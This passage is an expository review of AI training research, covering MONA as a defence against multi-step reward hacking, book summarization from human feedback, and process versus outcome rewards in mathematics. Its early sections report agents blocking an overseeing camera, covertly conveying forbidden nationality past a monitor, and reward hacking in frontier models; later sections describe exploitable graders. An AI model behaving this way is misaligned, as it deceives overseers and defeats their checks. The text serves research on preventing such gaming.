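Farquhar and colleagues tested a way to reduce one kind of reward gaming, which they call reward hacking. Single-step hacking earns a high reward through one undesired action, while multi-step hacking requires at least two actions, none of which is enough alone. Multi-step hacking can be much harder to detect, since each action may look harmless.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits an action with the rewards that come after it. If r<sub>i</sub> is the reward at step i and T is the last step, it chooses the action at step i to maximize the expected value of r<sub>i</sub> + r<sub>i+1</sub> + … + r<sub>T</sub>. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces this sum with

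$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}.$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same rewards.

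| Environment | What the agent should do | What ordinary reinforcement learning taught | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write ten tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but overly simple tests, and programs that passed them without solving the problem | Lower measured reward, but better programs according to separate tests |
| Loan applications | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the new text | Summaries that conveyed nationality without mentioning it | About the best score possible without using nationality |
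| Camera Dropbox, a grid with two boxes | Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in both boxes | One box, with the camera left alone |

In the loan experiment's artificial data, the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time, so an agent could gain by using nationality. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and both agents learned to avoid the penalty. To check what the agents had learned, the researchers changed only the nationality in the application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality in its summaries, so the monitor had not taught it to do this. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning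 nationality before this training.

The researchers built each of these environments to have a tempting multi-step exploit, and the two with language models last only two steps. In the programming task, they also told the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had too little room to improve. They also tried a series of auctions in which two agents could gain by colluding. The agents sometimes explored collusion but never settled on it, even with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the auctions couldn't show whether MONA helps.

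The multi-step hack can return, depending on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the outcome as the approval. The hack returned as the agent quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which influenced the fixed model's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to give approval. At the safe end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer complete the task personally. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real outcome, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. They expect it will often be best for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.

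Delegating the prediction to experts can also fail. If the overseer sets up a prediction market on the loan decisions, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the agent is cheating. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why it did so well.

A drawback of MONA is that it also gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, which experts first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought closer monitoring was the better first step for those systems.

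The MONA paper proves that MONA can do better than imitation. Suppose the approval for an action is the total reward an expert could expect to collect afterwards. An agent that perfectly maximizes the immediate reward plus this approval will get at least as much reward as the expert from any starting state, because it chooses the best next action as though the expert would take over from there, and the expert's own action is always one of the options. An exact imitator only matches the expert. The proof assumes that the agent can always take the action that scores best, so it doesn't cover a learner with too little capacity to do so.

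MONA would not prevent answer D. In approval-based amplification, the overseer already grades each answer by itself, so giving answer D is a single-step hack, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA doesn't stop those. A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its approval, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. In the programming environment, it could still cheat in one step by writing a program that only lists the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues advise making the steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, so the method again depends on reliable evaluation of each step.

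Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied approval that comes from a trained model instead of an exact calculation. In the data released with the original MONA paper, a neural-network agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, while one trained with MONA never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath trained two classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. The best agent trained on this approval never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

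An agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat, so this result doesn't show that learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back.

### Reward gaming in larger systems

Dai predicted that reward gaming would become more common as researchers put more computation into reinforcement learning, and later evidence mostly supports this. In June 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, which *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites. The speaker in the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control* says that agents trained with a lot of reinforcement learning show amplified versions of problems such as reward hacking,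 but doubts that these are fundamentally different from the problems of earlier models.

Gao and colleagues measured an effect like the one in the lease table. According to Heath's summary, they trained models on a learned reward and checked the results against a better standard. Performance by that standard first rose and then fell as the models optimized the learned reward further.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how the problem appears in agents that use tools. An agent may run a search because the reward requires one, then ignore the results and guess the answer from what it already knows. The survey attributes such behaviour to sparse supervision and fragile evaluations. The remedies it lists include MONA and rewards for individual tool calls.

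These results support Dai's expectation that reinforcement learning will find flaws in a reward. But none of them comes from a learner overseen by a team of its own copies, so they don't show whether security amplification could remove the flaws faster than training finds them.

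## Summarizing books: demonstrations and ratings on the same decomposition

In 2021, OpenAI trained a model on human judgements of a divided task, which Ought had not done, and on human demonstrations of the same small steps. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) taught versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels. Reading a book took a person more than 12 hours on average, and summarizing it took another hour. Labellers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books in the time they needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons of small pieces.

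### From passages to a whole book

GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, at chapter breaks or other gaps where possible. The model summarized every passage in at most 128 tokens. It then summarized each group of 10 to 13 consecutive summaries, which left about 20 per book. It kept combining up to eight summaries at a time until only one remained, usually after three rounds in all.

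These tasks form a tree. The leaves at the bottom summarize passages of the book, and the node at the top summarizes all of it. A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense by itself, so the model also received its own summaries of what came before. To summarize pages 5 and 6, for example, it read those pages and its summaries of pages 1 to 4.

Every node is the same kind of task, so one model could handle them all, and it didn't have to learn how to split the book. Wu and colleagues describe their method as iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition, but they left out distillation, so the model had to work through the whole tree for every book.

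### Copying first, then comparing

Training at any node had three stages.

1. Labellers wrote a summary of the text at that node, and the model trained to copy it by supervised learning.
2. The model wrote two summaries of the same text, and a labeller chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices.
3. The model trained by reinforcement learning to write summaries that the reward model scored highly, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the copying model.

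The reward model gives each summary a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts the labeller's choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the reward model expects labellers to prefer A 73% of the time.

Wu and colleagues repeated the second and third stages many times. They started each round of reinforcement learning from the latest copying model, because the models trained on reward lost variety in unhelpful ways. At one point, the model strongly favoured summaries that opened by saying somebody "reflects".

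The same three stages moved up the tree in phases.

| Phase | Where the human demonstrations and comparisons came from | What the model practised in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| First leaves | The 10 to 13 passages at the start of a book | Those passages, in order |
| First subtree | Those passages and the one node that combines them | The passages in order, then the combined summary |
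| Full tree | Any node, chosen by picking a level at random and then a node on that level | Several neighbouring nodes, then the node that combines them |

Starting at the bottom made sense because above the leaves, the model reads its own summaries. Those summaries change whenever training changes the model, and labellers waste their time if they have to work from nonsense. Extra training on passages alone usually improved the combined summaries one level up. Wu and colleagues had no fixed rule for when to move up a level, and did so once the lower summaries seemed good enough.

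Each node also had its own reward, and a rating of the combined summary never affected the reward for the passages below it. The experiment therefore compares copying each step with grading each step, and doesn't test a reward for the final result.

### Ratings of whole books

For the main test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which GPT-3 had seen in training. Two labellers read each book and wrote their own summaries, then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

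At 175 billion parameters, the model that imitated demonstrations and then trained on comparisons did significantly better than the model that only imitated demonstrations. At 6 billion parameters, the improvement was smaller. Over 5% of the best large model's summaries were rated 6, which OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) gives as roughly the average for a human-written summary, and over 15% were rated 5. On average, the models' summaries were still rated far below those written by people.

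The summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* illustrate the difference. The highest-rated summary from the model trained on reward covers his election, the Affordable Care Act and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. The highest-rated one from the model trained to imitate demonstrations omits that he won the presidency but mentions a woman called Laura who has breast cancer.

The smaller model gained less from ratings than the larger one. Ought's argument might suggest the opposite, since the smaller model is presumably worse at imitating demonstrations. Perhaps it wrote too few good summaries for the reward to reinforce. The result shows at least that a model that imitates poorly won't necessarily benefit much from training on ratings.

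The whole-book test also wasn't an even comparison, because the models trained on reward had used much more human data. Wu and colleagues ran a separate experiment to measure the effect of the extra data.

### What an hour of labelling buys

This experiment used a model with 6 billion parameters and only the passages at the start of each book. The same labellers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons. This matters because reinforcement learning beat even the human-written summaries in an earlier study, but those summaries came from Reddit and were often poor.

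A labeller took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary, and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Including reading time, a demonstration took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison took 4. Labellers usually made three comparisons per passage, which spread out the reading time and brought the measured average down to 1.8 minutes per comparison. These figures give the following totals.

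| Human data | Approximate labelling time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 hours | About equal to the next row |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 690 hours | About equal to the row above |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 hours | Clearly worse than the next row |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 hours | Clearly better than the row above |

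So once OpenAI had 10,000 demonstrations, another 300 hours of comparisons improved the model more than another 1,080 hours of demonstrations.

This is striking because a comparison between two summaries contains at most one bit of information, while a written summary may contain thousands. But the labellers were comparing summaries the model had written itself, so each choice showed which of its own attempts was better. That fits Ought's argument. The second 10,000 demonstrations may also have mostly repeated what the first 10,000 had taught, and these results can't separate the two explanations. The experiment also used human ratings to compare the models, which may favour a model trained to please human raters.

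Both models faced the same passages, so an easier decomposition can't explain the difference between them. But every model trained on reward had first been trained to imitate several thousand demonstrations, so the experiment only compares ways to continue training from there. Wu and colleagues claim an advantage for comparisons only after the model has reached a certain quality.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, varied the starting point as well. In more than 1,000 training runs on models with up to 8 billion parameters, they divided budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and comparisons. Their tasks included summarizing Reddit posts and solving school mathematics problems. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula above but replaces r(A) with β ln(p(A)/q(A)),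 where p(A) is the probability the learner gives to A, q(A) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β is a constant. The learner can therefore raise a preferred answer's score only by making that answer more likely than it was at the start.

Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, the best mixture usually contained more comparisons than demonstrations. On summarization, 5,000 examples with a quarter demonstrations worked about as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations.

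Leaving out demonstrations was usually a mistake. On mathematics, the untrained models often answered in a word or two, and they didn't learn to write out their steps in the required format from comparisons alone. First spending less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations raised their scores by 15 to 20%. On summarization, however, the larger models eventually improved from comparisons alone.

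These results support OpenAI's order of training, but they don't settle how grading the learner's own work compares with copying from the start. The comparisons came from existing datasets, so no one graded the learner's own answers. The best mixture of demonstrations and comparisons also depends on what each costs. Raghavendra and colleagues estimate that a human demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison, a smaller gap than OpenAI found in the time each took. They still favour spending most of a large budget on comparisons unless demonstrations are much cheaper.

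### How good steps make a bad summary

The whole-book summaries received much lower ratings than the summaries at any single level of the tree, partly because mistakes in lower-level summaries carry into the summaries above them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

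The labellers' grades could not correct this at the next level, because Wu and colleagues told them to judge a summary only against the text the model had received. If that text mentions a proposal, a summary that repeats it counts as accurate. Ought's judges had a similar difficulty when they saw one link of an argument without the film review behind it.

Labellers most often reported that summaries mixed up characters. In the novel *In an Instant*, a car crash kills a girl called Finn, who watches over the survivors as a ghost. In one summary by the 175-billion-parameter model trained on reward, the crash kills her friend Mo, who then appears at a wedding and sends someone to dance with her mother. The model could not look up who had died because its input contained only the summaries.

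The summaries also tended to read as lists of events. Suppose a wife's resentment of her husband shows in one sentence of every chapter. Each step has to cut its text to between a fifth and a tenth of its length, so a sensible summary of any one chapter omits that sentence, and a labeller would be right to prefer that summary. The resentment then never reaches the top-level summary, although it may be what the novel is about. Better imitation or grading of the individual steps won't fix this. Mystery novels have a related problem, because a detail in chapter 2 may matter only because of what happens in chapter 30.

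Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the losses in such a system by writing the fraction of the ideal score that it keeps as a product:

$$\rho_{\text{sys}}=\rho_{\text{task}}\times\rho_{\text{agg}}\times\rho_{\text{model}}.$$

The first factor is the share of the ideal score that the best possible combiner could reach from perfect notes on each part. The second is the share of that score that the actual combiner reaches from the same notes. The third is the share of the actual combiner's score that remains when a real model writes the notes. If each factor is 0.9, the system keeps 73% of the ideal score. Losing the wife's resentment lowers the first factor, because the notes on each chapter are too short to include it.

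Better instructions can prevent some losses. Suppose two workers split a list to find its second-smallest number. One receives 3, 8 and 9, and the other receives 1, 2 and 7. If each reports the second-smallest number in its own part, the combiner gets 8 and 2 and cannot tell that the answer is 2. If each reports its two smallest numbers, the combiner gets 3, 8, 1 and 2 and can find the answer. It is much harder to say in advance what every chapter summary of a novel should keep.

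Updating a single running summary after each passage, instead of using a tree, rewrites the early material repeatedly. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), which studies the merging of search results, calculates that merging N pieces one at a time into M can rewrite the same piece up to N − M times, while merging in pairs rewrites it only about log₂(N/M) times. For 64 pieces and one final text, that is up to 63 rewrites versus 6. In *BooookScore* (2023), a study of book summaries by later language models, the tree gave more coherent summaries than running updates did, though sometimes less detailed ones.

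Wu and colleagues wanted labellers and the model to consult the original text whenever the summaries were confusing, but GPT-3 couldn't read enough at once. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) tried something similar with Llama 3.1 models, adding relevant source passages each time the model merged summaries. The resulting summaries were more faithful to the source than those produced by plain merging or by asking the model for a summary directly.

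A reward also needs to be tied to the source. *MaxIM* (2026) argues that if a model is rewarded only for summaries that help predict an answer, it can invent plausible text that points to the answer. The proposed training therefore adds a consistency term.

### Training higher in the tree

Training on the full tree gave no clear benefit, though in theory more reinforcement learning on the top-level summaries could turn a list of events into a story. Models trained only on the first subtree, which consists of the opening passages and the one node above them, summarized whole books about as well. On BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries, the 175-billion-parameter first-subtree model scored 43.2 on a measure of shared words, and the full-tree model scored 41.5. The last large model that OpenAI trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

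Wu and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The upper nodes had worse input, and labellers agreed with one another less when the input was incoherent. Training may also have neglected the leaves, which made up only about a third of the practice tasks but nearly nine tenths of the nodes in a real tree. One full-tree model did get worse at the lower levels and better at the higher ones, but the last model was worse at every level, so neglect of the leaves probably isn't the explanation. They also could not rule out a programming error or bad luck.

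The result is therefore weak evidence about the value of grading higher steps, but it does show that skill at combining summaries can carry over to levels where the model never practised.

### Does dividing a book still help?

OpenAI had to divide books because GPT-3 couldn't read them whole. Many newer models can, though not necessarily well. Xu and colleagues compared dividing texts of about 128,000 tokens with reading them whole, using models from 2024. They scored summaries by word overlap with a reference and also asked the models to identify a character whose name was hidden in a script.

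| Task and model | Whole text at once | Pieces of 1,000 tokens | Best size of piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, GPT-4o mini | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Summary, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Hidden character, GPT-4o mini | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Hidden character, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Dividing helped with summaries if the pieces were large enough, and 4,000 to 16,000 tokens worked best. Pieces of 1,000 tokens, which are still longer than GPT-3's passages, gave worse results than reading everything at once. Dividing never helped with the hidden characters. This is worrying for novels, where keeping track of people was already the main difficulty. A count of shared words is also a poor measure of whether a summary has the right person doing the right thing.

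Xu and colleagues also prove that, for long enough texts, dividing the text must work better than reading it whole if a single reader's losses grow faster than the text's length and each piece adds only a limited loss. If a model copes better with length, the text must be longer before this holds. *ChunkRank* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on questions about documents that fitted within its limit. When one place in the document contained the answer, reading the pieces separately worked as well as reading the whole. When the model had to connect facts from different places, it scored 55.1 with the whole document and 34.6 with the pieces. But the divided version took the first answer that any piece produced, so it had no step for connecting the facts.

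Dividing a text can also reduce how much of it a model has to read. In *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026), a system that used a document's structure to select passages answered 81% of questions about short articles correctly. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the model given the full article, although the system read only about a quarter of the text. A model summarizing a novel can't skip three quarters of it so easily, because there is no question to identify the relevant parts.

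Famous books further complicate these tests because a model may remember them, so a good summary may owe little to whether the model read the book whole or in pieces. When Wu and colleagues gave their model a *Harry Potter* book with many of the names changed, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, one of the names they had replaced. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text of 25 well-known books with summaries they wrote from memory. The summaries from the full text were usually better, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, the summaries from memory were often better.

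## Worked mathematics solutions: copied, graded, or scored for similarity

No program can reliably tell whether a book summary is good, so OpenAI had people compare the summaries. School mathematics is easier to grade because a program can check the final answer. Worked solutions also show the steps, and researchers have used them to train models in three ways. The model can copy the solutions, it can write its own and earn a reward for a correct answer or for each correct step, or a program can reward each of its steps for resembling the expert's.

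### Right answers and right reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared copying with grading on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with written solutions. Their 70-billion-parameter language model wrote out its steps before answering.

To teach the model by copying, Uesato and colleagues trained it on about 7,100 of the written solutions. To teach it by reward, they included only five written solutions in its instructions as examples and had it attempt each training problem 96 times. A program kept the attempts that ended in the right answer, the model trained to copy those, and the cycle repeated. They count this as reinforcement learning, although each update trains the model to copy its own solutions, which the reward selects.

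They also trained two graders. The outcome grader estimates, after each step of a solution, the chance that the final answer will be right. A program can produce its training labels by checking final answers. The step grader estimates the chance that all the steps so far are correct. To train it, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave labels for 9,856 steps.

Each grader's scores can be used to choose among the model's 96 attempts at a test problem and as the reward during training. With the outcome grader, the model trained on its highest-scoring complete solution to each problem. With the step grader, it wrote 96 versions of the next step, kept the highest-scoring one, and continued from it.

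Uesato and colleagues report two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of all problems that the model answers incorrectly. The reasoning error is the share of its solutions with correct final answers in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

| Training | How the system chooses among 96 attempts | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
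| Reward for final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying written solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Copying written solutions | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward for final answers | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from the outcome grader | Outcome grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Copying, then reward from the outcome grader | Outcome grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Copying, then reward from the step grader | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

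Without a grader, copying solutions and rewarding final answers led to almost the same final-answer error, but rewarding final answers produced more correct answers with faulty reasoning. Out of 1,000 problems, the copying model would answer 777 correctly, 89 of them with a faulty step. The model trained on final answers would answer 765 correctly, 151 of them with a faulty step.

The reasoning is worse because a program that checks only the answer rewards any solution that reaches the right answer, even if its reasoning is faulty. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model must find how many masks he uses in two days. The model trained on final answers correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then by 2 again, but explained the second multiplication with "there are 2 days in a day". The program would still keep such a solution for the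 model to copy, because its answer, 12, is correct.

Rewarding answers saves a lot of human work, because it needs only one to four tokens of human labelling per problem, while a written solution takes hundreds. It also did better than copying when the model had only one attempt and picked the most likely token each time, with a final-answer error of 36.4% against 41.1%. The two methods performed equally well only when the system took a vote among 96 attempts.

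The outcome grader learned only from final answers, yet its predictions agreed with the human marks on individual steps 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. Training on this grader's scores instead of on final answers cut the reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5% without using any human marks on steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. By contrast, an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

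The reasoning error rates are rough estimates from 200 solutions per model. For the model trained on final answers, the rate is 7.9% if we count only mistakes that both raters found and 31.7% if we count mistakes that either rater found. For the copying model, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%. The gap between the two models is therefore plausible but not precisely measured, and the differences among the best systems in the table are too small to rank them.

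### Answer checkers, step graders and written criteria

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) says that rewarding answers a program can check has since become the standard way to teach models to reason. The checker can be very simple. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints one that finds the solution's final answer and gives one point if it matches the recorded answer exactly. A second function adds 0.2 points for the word "Step" or "Therefore" and 0.3 for a boxed answer. Like other checkers that compare strings, the first function rejects equivalent answers written in a different form. A wrong solution can still get half a point from the second function for its layout.

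A better program can fix both faults, but it can't help with problems the learner never solves. The most common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the learner make several attempts at a problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal, so the learner has nothing to learn from. A learner that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail every attempt in a group of eight 92% of the time.

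Step graders can reward partial progress, but labels for them are expensive. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that a human expert must judge every step, or a formal verifier must check each inference. It also considers labelling only every kth step as a compromise.

The marks for each step then have to be combined into one reward. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examines two families of open step graders that need different rules for this. One estimates the chance of success after each step, so the reward is its last mark. The other looks for the first error, so the reward is its lowest mark. A solution with marks of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 would get a reward of 0.9 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second.

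A reliable grader should give a solution the same mark after a harmless rewording and a much lower mark after someone inserts an invented step. *Reward Under Attack* tests for both, and also trains a learner against the graders to see whether it can exploit them. According to *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), most evaluations measure how well a grader locates errors or ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones, but not how it behaves when solutions are written to raise its score. A solution that fools the grader may be too rare to appear in an ordinary test and still become common in training.

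Uesato and colleagues saw little sign of this in 2022. They kept the grader fixed throughout training for the models that had first copied written solutions, because retraining it had made no significant difference in preliminary trials. But they trained for only five rounds, and in each round the models copied selected solutions, which limited the search for flaws in the grader.

Graders can also work from written criteria. For a problem about a train journey, these might require the solution to convert minutes to hours and then divide distance by time. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a judge apply such criteria to each step. On six mathematics benchmarks, it reports beating the best previous method by 3.57 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 2.75 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. Its rate of faithful reasoning rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. For proofs,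 which may have no final answer to check, *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes graders that write out their own reasoning before judging.

### Rewarding a step for resembling the expert's

An expert's solution can still supply a reward when the learner never reaches the right answer and nobody has labelled its steps. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) rewards each step the learner writes according to how closely its wording matches the expert's step.

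They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The data were 1,000 difficult questions from the s1K-1.1 collection, with solutions by DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model. Another model rewrote the solutions as numbered steps with titles. The researchers discarded any rewrites that didn't fit the format and held back 60 questions to choose between versions of the trained model.

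A solution with N steps provides N − 1 exercises. In each one, the learner sees the question and all the expert's steps up to some point. Deng and colleagues found that it also helps to show the title of the next step. The learner writes some private notes and then the step itself. The program ignores the notes and compares only the step with the expert's, using the formula

$$R=\frac{2M}{T}.$$

Here T is the combined length of the two steps, and M is the total length of the passages they share. To find M, the program takes the longest run of text that appears in both steps, then repeats the search separately on the text to its left and to its right. R is 1 for identical steps and 0 for steps with nothing in common. A step in the wrong format gets −1.

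The learner makes eight attempts at each exercise, and GRPO makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. The program skips exercises in which all eight score about the same. Because the score varies continuously, even eight wrong steps will usually get different rewards. Training uses no KL penalty.

### A wrong step that scores 0.89

The formula compares wording, which can differ even when the mathematics is the same. Suppose the problem is to solve 3x + 5 = 20, and the expert's first step is "Subtract 5 from both sides: 3x = 15". The table shows how three possible steps by the learner score when the formula counts words, numbers and symbols, and when it counts single characters.

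| The learner's step | Correct? | R, by words and symbols | R, by characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Subtract 5 from both sides: 3x = 15" | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Subtract 5 from both sides: 3x = 25" | No | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| "Taking 5 away gives 15 = 3x" | Yes | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The expert's step has nine elements when split into words and symbols. The wrong step also has nine and shares eight of them, so R is 16/18. The differently worded correct step has seven elements, but the program matches only "5" and "3x". It can't also match "15" and the equals sign because they come in the opposite order, so R is 4/16.

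If four of the learner's eight attempts give the wrong step and four give the correct step in different words from the expert's, the average reward is 0.57 and the standard deviation is 0.32. GRPO then adjusts the rewards to +1 for every wrong attempt and −1 for every correct one, so training teaches the learner that 20 − 5 is 25. A learner can avoid this if it sometimes writes the expert's exact words, which score highest, but otherwise it will learn to prefer the wrong step. Similarly, a block-stacking robot may do best by some measures of similarity if it always knocks over the blocks.

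In longer steps, the penalty for a small mistake is even smaller. If both steps have 60 elements and differ in one number, R is 0.98. Ignoring word order wouldn't solve the problem either. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, tried a reward that divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that appear in either. By this measure, the wrong step in the example scores 0.80 and the differently worded correct one 0.33. The study points out that such a reward doesn't check whether the reasoning is valid, and found it less effective than one based on paths through a network of medical facts.

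The reward can still teach something useful if, on average, correct steps resemble the expert's more than wrong ones do. That may often be true in mathematics, especially when the learner knows the title of the step. If the title is "Subtract 5 from both sides", there are few sensible ways to continue. Deng and colleagues measured only the effect on the trained model, not how often this is true for the solutions in s1K-1.1.

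### What similarity added

They tested the models on problems from three mathematics competitions, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and on the Minerva Math collection. The averages cover seven scores, one for Minerva Math and two for each competition. Of the two competition scores, one is for the model's most likely solution and the other is the average of 32 attempts.

| Training on the 1,000 questions | Average score |
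|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Copying R1's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Copying R1's final solutions | 16.3 |
| Reward for final answers | 24.5 |
| Copying the final solutions, then reward for final answers | 17.4 |
| Reward for final answers, starting partway through the expert's solution | 26.6 |
| Reward for similarity to the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Reward for similarity to each step | 26.9 |
| Reward for similarity to each step, then for final answers | 28.3 |

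The paper reports an average of 27.6 for step-by-step similarity, but the seven scores in that row average 26.9. The improvement over the untrained model is therefore 2.3 points, not 3.0.

Copying made the model much worse, and rewarding final answers afterwards recovered little of the lost performance. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, a small amount of copying prepared models well for reinforcement learning, but those models copied short answers to problems made from operations they had already learned. R1's solutions may have been too difficult for this model to copy well. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) also found that copying a stronger model's answers reduced a model's ability in mathematics, while training on the judgements of a smaller grader didn't. Its explanation is that copying forces the learner to match a particular distribution of outputs and can overwrite what it already knew, while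 a reward doesn't affect abilities that it doesn't penalize.

The comparison between similarity and other rewards is closer. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. With step-by-step similarity, the model's most likely solutions to AIME 2025 were correct on four problems instead of two, but its average over 32 attempts fell from 7.5% to 7.1%. Without the single-solution scores for the three competitions, the overall gain from similarity shrinks to 1.5 points. Deng and colleagues give no margins of error.

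It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from rewarding similarity. The method that starts partway through the expert's solution doesn't score the learner's wording for similarity. It starts near the end, where the right answer is easy to reach, and gradually moves the starting point back. Using the same solutions, it scored 26.6, only 0.3 points less than step-by-step similarity. Perhaps practising from the middle of a good solution helps most, whatever the reward. However, rewarding similarity to the whole solution also beat rewarding final answers, by 1.4 points, without giving the learner any of the expert's steps.

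Choosing which exercises to train on mattered about as much as anything else. When the program didn't skip exercises with nearly equal scores, the model scored only 24.7, about the same as before training.

Training on similarity and then on final answers gave the best result. This was also true for a model with 3 billion parameters, which scored 16.4 untrained, 17.7 after training on final answers alone, and 19.5 after training on both in sequence. This order makes sense because similarity can teach the learner something when it can't yet solve the problems. Once it can solve some of them, it can learn from the final-answer reward, which doesn't depend on how it words the steps, so it should be able to unlearn mistakes like 3x = 25.

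In the exercises, the learner always continues from the expert's earlier steps, whereas in a test it has to continue from its own, including any mistakes. Cai and colleagues criticize ordinary copying for the same mismatch.

Deng and colleagues also applied the method to software repair, using 5,000 recorded repair sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When told which files to edit, their model fixed 14.8% of the problems, compared with 8.4% for an earlier model trained by copying. Better demonstrations may explain part of the difference. Deng and colleagues call the comparison fair because both models started from the same base model, but the earlier one dates from 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet existed, so it must have been trained on different demonstrations.

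### When resemblance is a good guide

No direct replication of the mathematics results seems to have appeared yet. Experiments on other tasks have had mixed results with similarity as a reward.

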